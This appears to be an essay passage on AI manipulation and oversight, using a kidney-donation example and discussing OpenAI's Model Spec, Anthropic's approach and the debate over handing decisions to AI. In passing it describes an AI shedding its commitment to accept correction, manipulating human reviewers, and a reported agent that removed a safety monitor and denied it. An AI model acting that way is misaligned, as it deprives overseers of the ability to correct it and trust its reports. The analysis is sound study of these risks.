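The AI helping the woman with her decision could defer to people, follow a written procedure, or follow a written procedure whose results people review. These options differ in who makes the philosophical choices and in what happens if those choices are wrong.

| | Deference alone | Procedure alone | Procedure with human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inputs and weights? | The woman, but the AI chooses how to put the question | Whoever writes the procedure | Its writers, but reviewers can change them |
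| How would anyone notice an error? | She regrets her decision, or someone else sees what happened | People outside the procedure complain | Reviewers test the rule before use and study complaints afterward |
| Could people reverse it? | They could correct the AI | Only if the AI still accepts correction | They could correct both the rule and the AI |

None of these could return a kidney once surgeons had removed it.

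Deference alone has the great advantage of respecting the woman's authority over her own body. Nobody else should decide whether she donates, however good their moral theory is. But an AI that only defers to her still has no guidance on how to present the facts. If it asks her, her preferences determine how much each consideration counts, and neither she nor the AI has to state those weights.

Errors are hard to notice because a person who has been manipulated often thinks she made a free choice. A friend who had heard the facts in a different order, or a hospital that compared many patients, might notice that something was wrong. If the same AI advised millions of people, it could influence them all in the same direction, even if each conversation looked reasonable.

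**A procedure alone** would treat every patient by the same rules, and people could inspect those rules before anyone used them. To see what it might recommend, suppose it is the Beisbart, Betz and Brun model and its writers supply three judgments about other cases: an AI must not flatter a customer to make him buy something, it must not delay bad news to influence how someone votes, and it may tell a smoker a moving true story because the story will probably persuade him to quit. They also supply the principle that an AI must never choose what it says, or how or when it says it, for its effect on someone's decision. The principle explains the first two judgments but contradicts the third.

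These four sentences have the same logical connections as Thomson's principle and her three trolley verdicts, so they get the same scores. With Freivogel's weights, the AI adopts the principle and gives up its judgment about the smoker. With the weights of 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10, it keeps all three judgments and rejects the principle.

Neither result settles how the AI should advise the woman. The principle forbids choosing an order for its effect on her decision, but does not specify which order to use, so the AI could comply by choosing at random. The three separate judgments imply nothing about her case. Somebody would have to add a sentence about her case and decide which principles imply it, and that person would be doing much of the philosophical reasoning.

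The program's score would not reveal an error, because a bad concept of manipulation can fit its own verdicts perfectly. Patients might complain, but an AI that relied only on the procedure would have no reason to let their complaints overrule it, and would consider them only if the procedure allowed them as new inputs.

The AI could also revise its views about correction if "I should let people correct me" is one of its commitments. In case C of the Beisbart, Betz and Brun model, the reasoner dropped a commitment only because her principle did not imply it, and an AI could drop this one for the same reason. Its programmers could prevent that by making acceptance of correction a fixed rule outside the procedure. That would be sensible, but the procedure would not have replaced deference, because the AI would still be deferring to people about correction.

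**A procedure with human review** would let people judge a rule before anyone needs it. For example, the procedure might recommend that an AI always tell a potential donor about the risks first. Reviewers could approve or reject this rule without knowing which patients it would affect. If they approved it, the AI's predictions about a particular woman would no longer influence what she hears first. Some American states similarly choose the order of candidates' names on a ballot by lot, because the order can affect how people vote.

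Reviewers could also test the rule by presenting the facts in different orders to different groups of volunteers, then comparing how well each group understood the risks and how many people later regretted their decision. They could also run the procedure with several sets of weights and use only the rules that every set supported. Either test could reveal a bad rule before it did much harm, though neither would establish what manipulation is.

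This works well when people can foresee and understand a type of case. In Carlsmith's example with a million bots, reviewers may have to either approve a result they cannot follow, which is hardly better than no review, or reject it and lose the benefit. If they have no time to decide, the AI needs a default, such as not going ahead. People could choose that default in advance, but doing nothing can also be harmful.

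The AI could also manipulate the reviewers through the way it presents its results. To make this harder, the reviewers could require a fixed format, work separately before comparing their conclusions, and ask a different AI to argue the other side. However, two AIs trained in similar ways might mislead people in similar ways. Reviewers would also need the time and authority to say no. If a company never acted on their objections, it would in practice be relying on the procedure alone.

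For the kidney decision, a reviewed procedure seems better than either alternative. It guides the AI without depending on the AI's predictions about one patient, and people can still correct the result. Its advantage is much smaller in cases that people cannot understand, and those cases were the main reason for wanting a procedure.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

AI developers do not give their models an explicit procedure for philosophy. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which introduces the version of October 29, 2026, explains that models increasingly need to understand human intentions and values. OpenAI wants them to use good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

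The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the document, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them. Developers who build applications can direct a model within those boundaries, and users can direct it within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. A chain of command determines which instructions apply when they conflict.

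This part resembles an explicit procedure because it settles many disputes by identifying whose instruction has priority. It does not settle what an instruction means in an unfamiliar case or how to weigh one value against another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, observes that the five values often conflict. He also complains that in many of the new examples several considerations already support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Thomson's trolley cases, by contrast, are useful to philosophers because they separate considerations that usually go together.

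In a passage of the Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because this undermines human agency. The model should consider how a user might respond to more information or time to think. For example, it can point out that she might regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made.

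Yudkowsky's example of Fred and the diamond shows how following the Spec differs from coherent extrapolated volition. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who followed Fred's volition would give him box B. A model that follows the Spec would tell him where the diamond is and let him choose, so that he stays in charge and can correct the model if it has misunderstood what he wants.

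The same policy would help the woman deciding about her kidney. The model should give her the facts about the operation and her brother, and perhaps suggest that she take some time. It should not decide what she would want on reflection and then arrange the facts to lead her to that choice. This rules out one kind of manipulation, but any order of presenting the facts may still influence her.

The new Spec also has a section on oversight, which Mowshowitz summarizes as requiring the model to actively support people's attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down, and to make its actions easy to understand. The model should report any disagreement with a decision and any signs that it or its oversight has gone wrong. It must not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden task. So the model can form and express its own view on a contested question, but it has to accept correction even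 when it disagrees.

OpenAI chooses most of the inputs itself. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, OpenAI writes that it wants AI that more people can understand and help shape. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the new version. Publishing the spec lets people criticize it, but OpenAI still decides which criticisms to accept. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 version leaves unchanged the red lines in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which treat human safety and human rights as paramount.

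A written policy also doesn't guarantee the behavior it describes. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and is testing new training methods to teach them its values. The week before the update, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. People noticed that error because removing a monitor is a definite act they could check. Subtle manipulation of a user would be much harder to find.

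Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude with the Spec's principles and rules of action. An approach based on character may cope better with cases that no rule covers, since a person of good character can often recognize manipulation without being able to define it. But it also leaves more of the philosophical reasoning to what the model has learned, which makes that reasoning harder to inspect beforehand. Oversight matters more if people cannot predict a model's judgments from the document. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

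### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

The spokesperson was responding to a dispute about Anthropic's longer-term views. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees agree among themselves that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, if it can do so safely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said publicly in February 2026 that people would want to turn over decisions to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions than an AI would.

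Supporters of handing decisions to AI compare it to self-driving cars. They argue that if statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should do much less of the driving. The comparison works where people agree on what counts as a good result and can measure it. People can count crashes, for example, and they don't need a theory of ethics to agree that fewer is better.

In a 2024 essay, Amodei imagined an economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using a standard derived from human values. People are unsure how wealth should be distributed, as Rawls recognized, and no statistic could show that an AI had distributed it fairly unless people already agreed on what fairness requires. The AI would need philosophical judgment, and people would have no independent way to measure its quality.

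Leaders at rival companies objected to handing over authority to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that it was extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it.

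Amodei replied that he did not believe people should surrender their free will to AI and that it was absurd to suggest he did. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports Amodei's view that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Amodei added that society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. The two positions can be consistent, since an elected government could let AIs control cars or hospital alarms and later reverse that decision.

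His reason for deference is legitimacy, meaning who has the right to decide, which does not depend on whether people or a procedure would reach better answers. A philosopher with an excellent theory of justice does not have the right to rule people who voted for something else. If that is correct, even a reliable procedure should inform democratic decisions without replacing them. Some people would make an exception where a vote could lead to a terrible and permanent result, but they would have to say who could declare the exception.

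Castro distinguishes between letting machines govern people and letting machines do more of the work and analysis that people do now. An AI that explains policies to voters would be an example of the second. But if it could predict how each voter would respond to different wordings, it could influence the election without any formal power. Democratic control would therefore also need rules about how AIs may present the facts, and the people who wrote those rules would have to decide what counts as manipulation.
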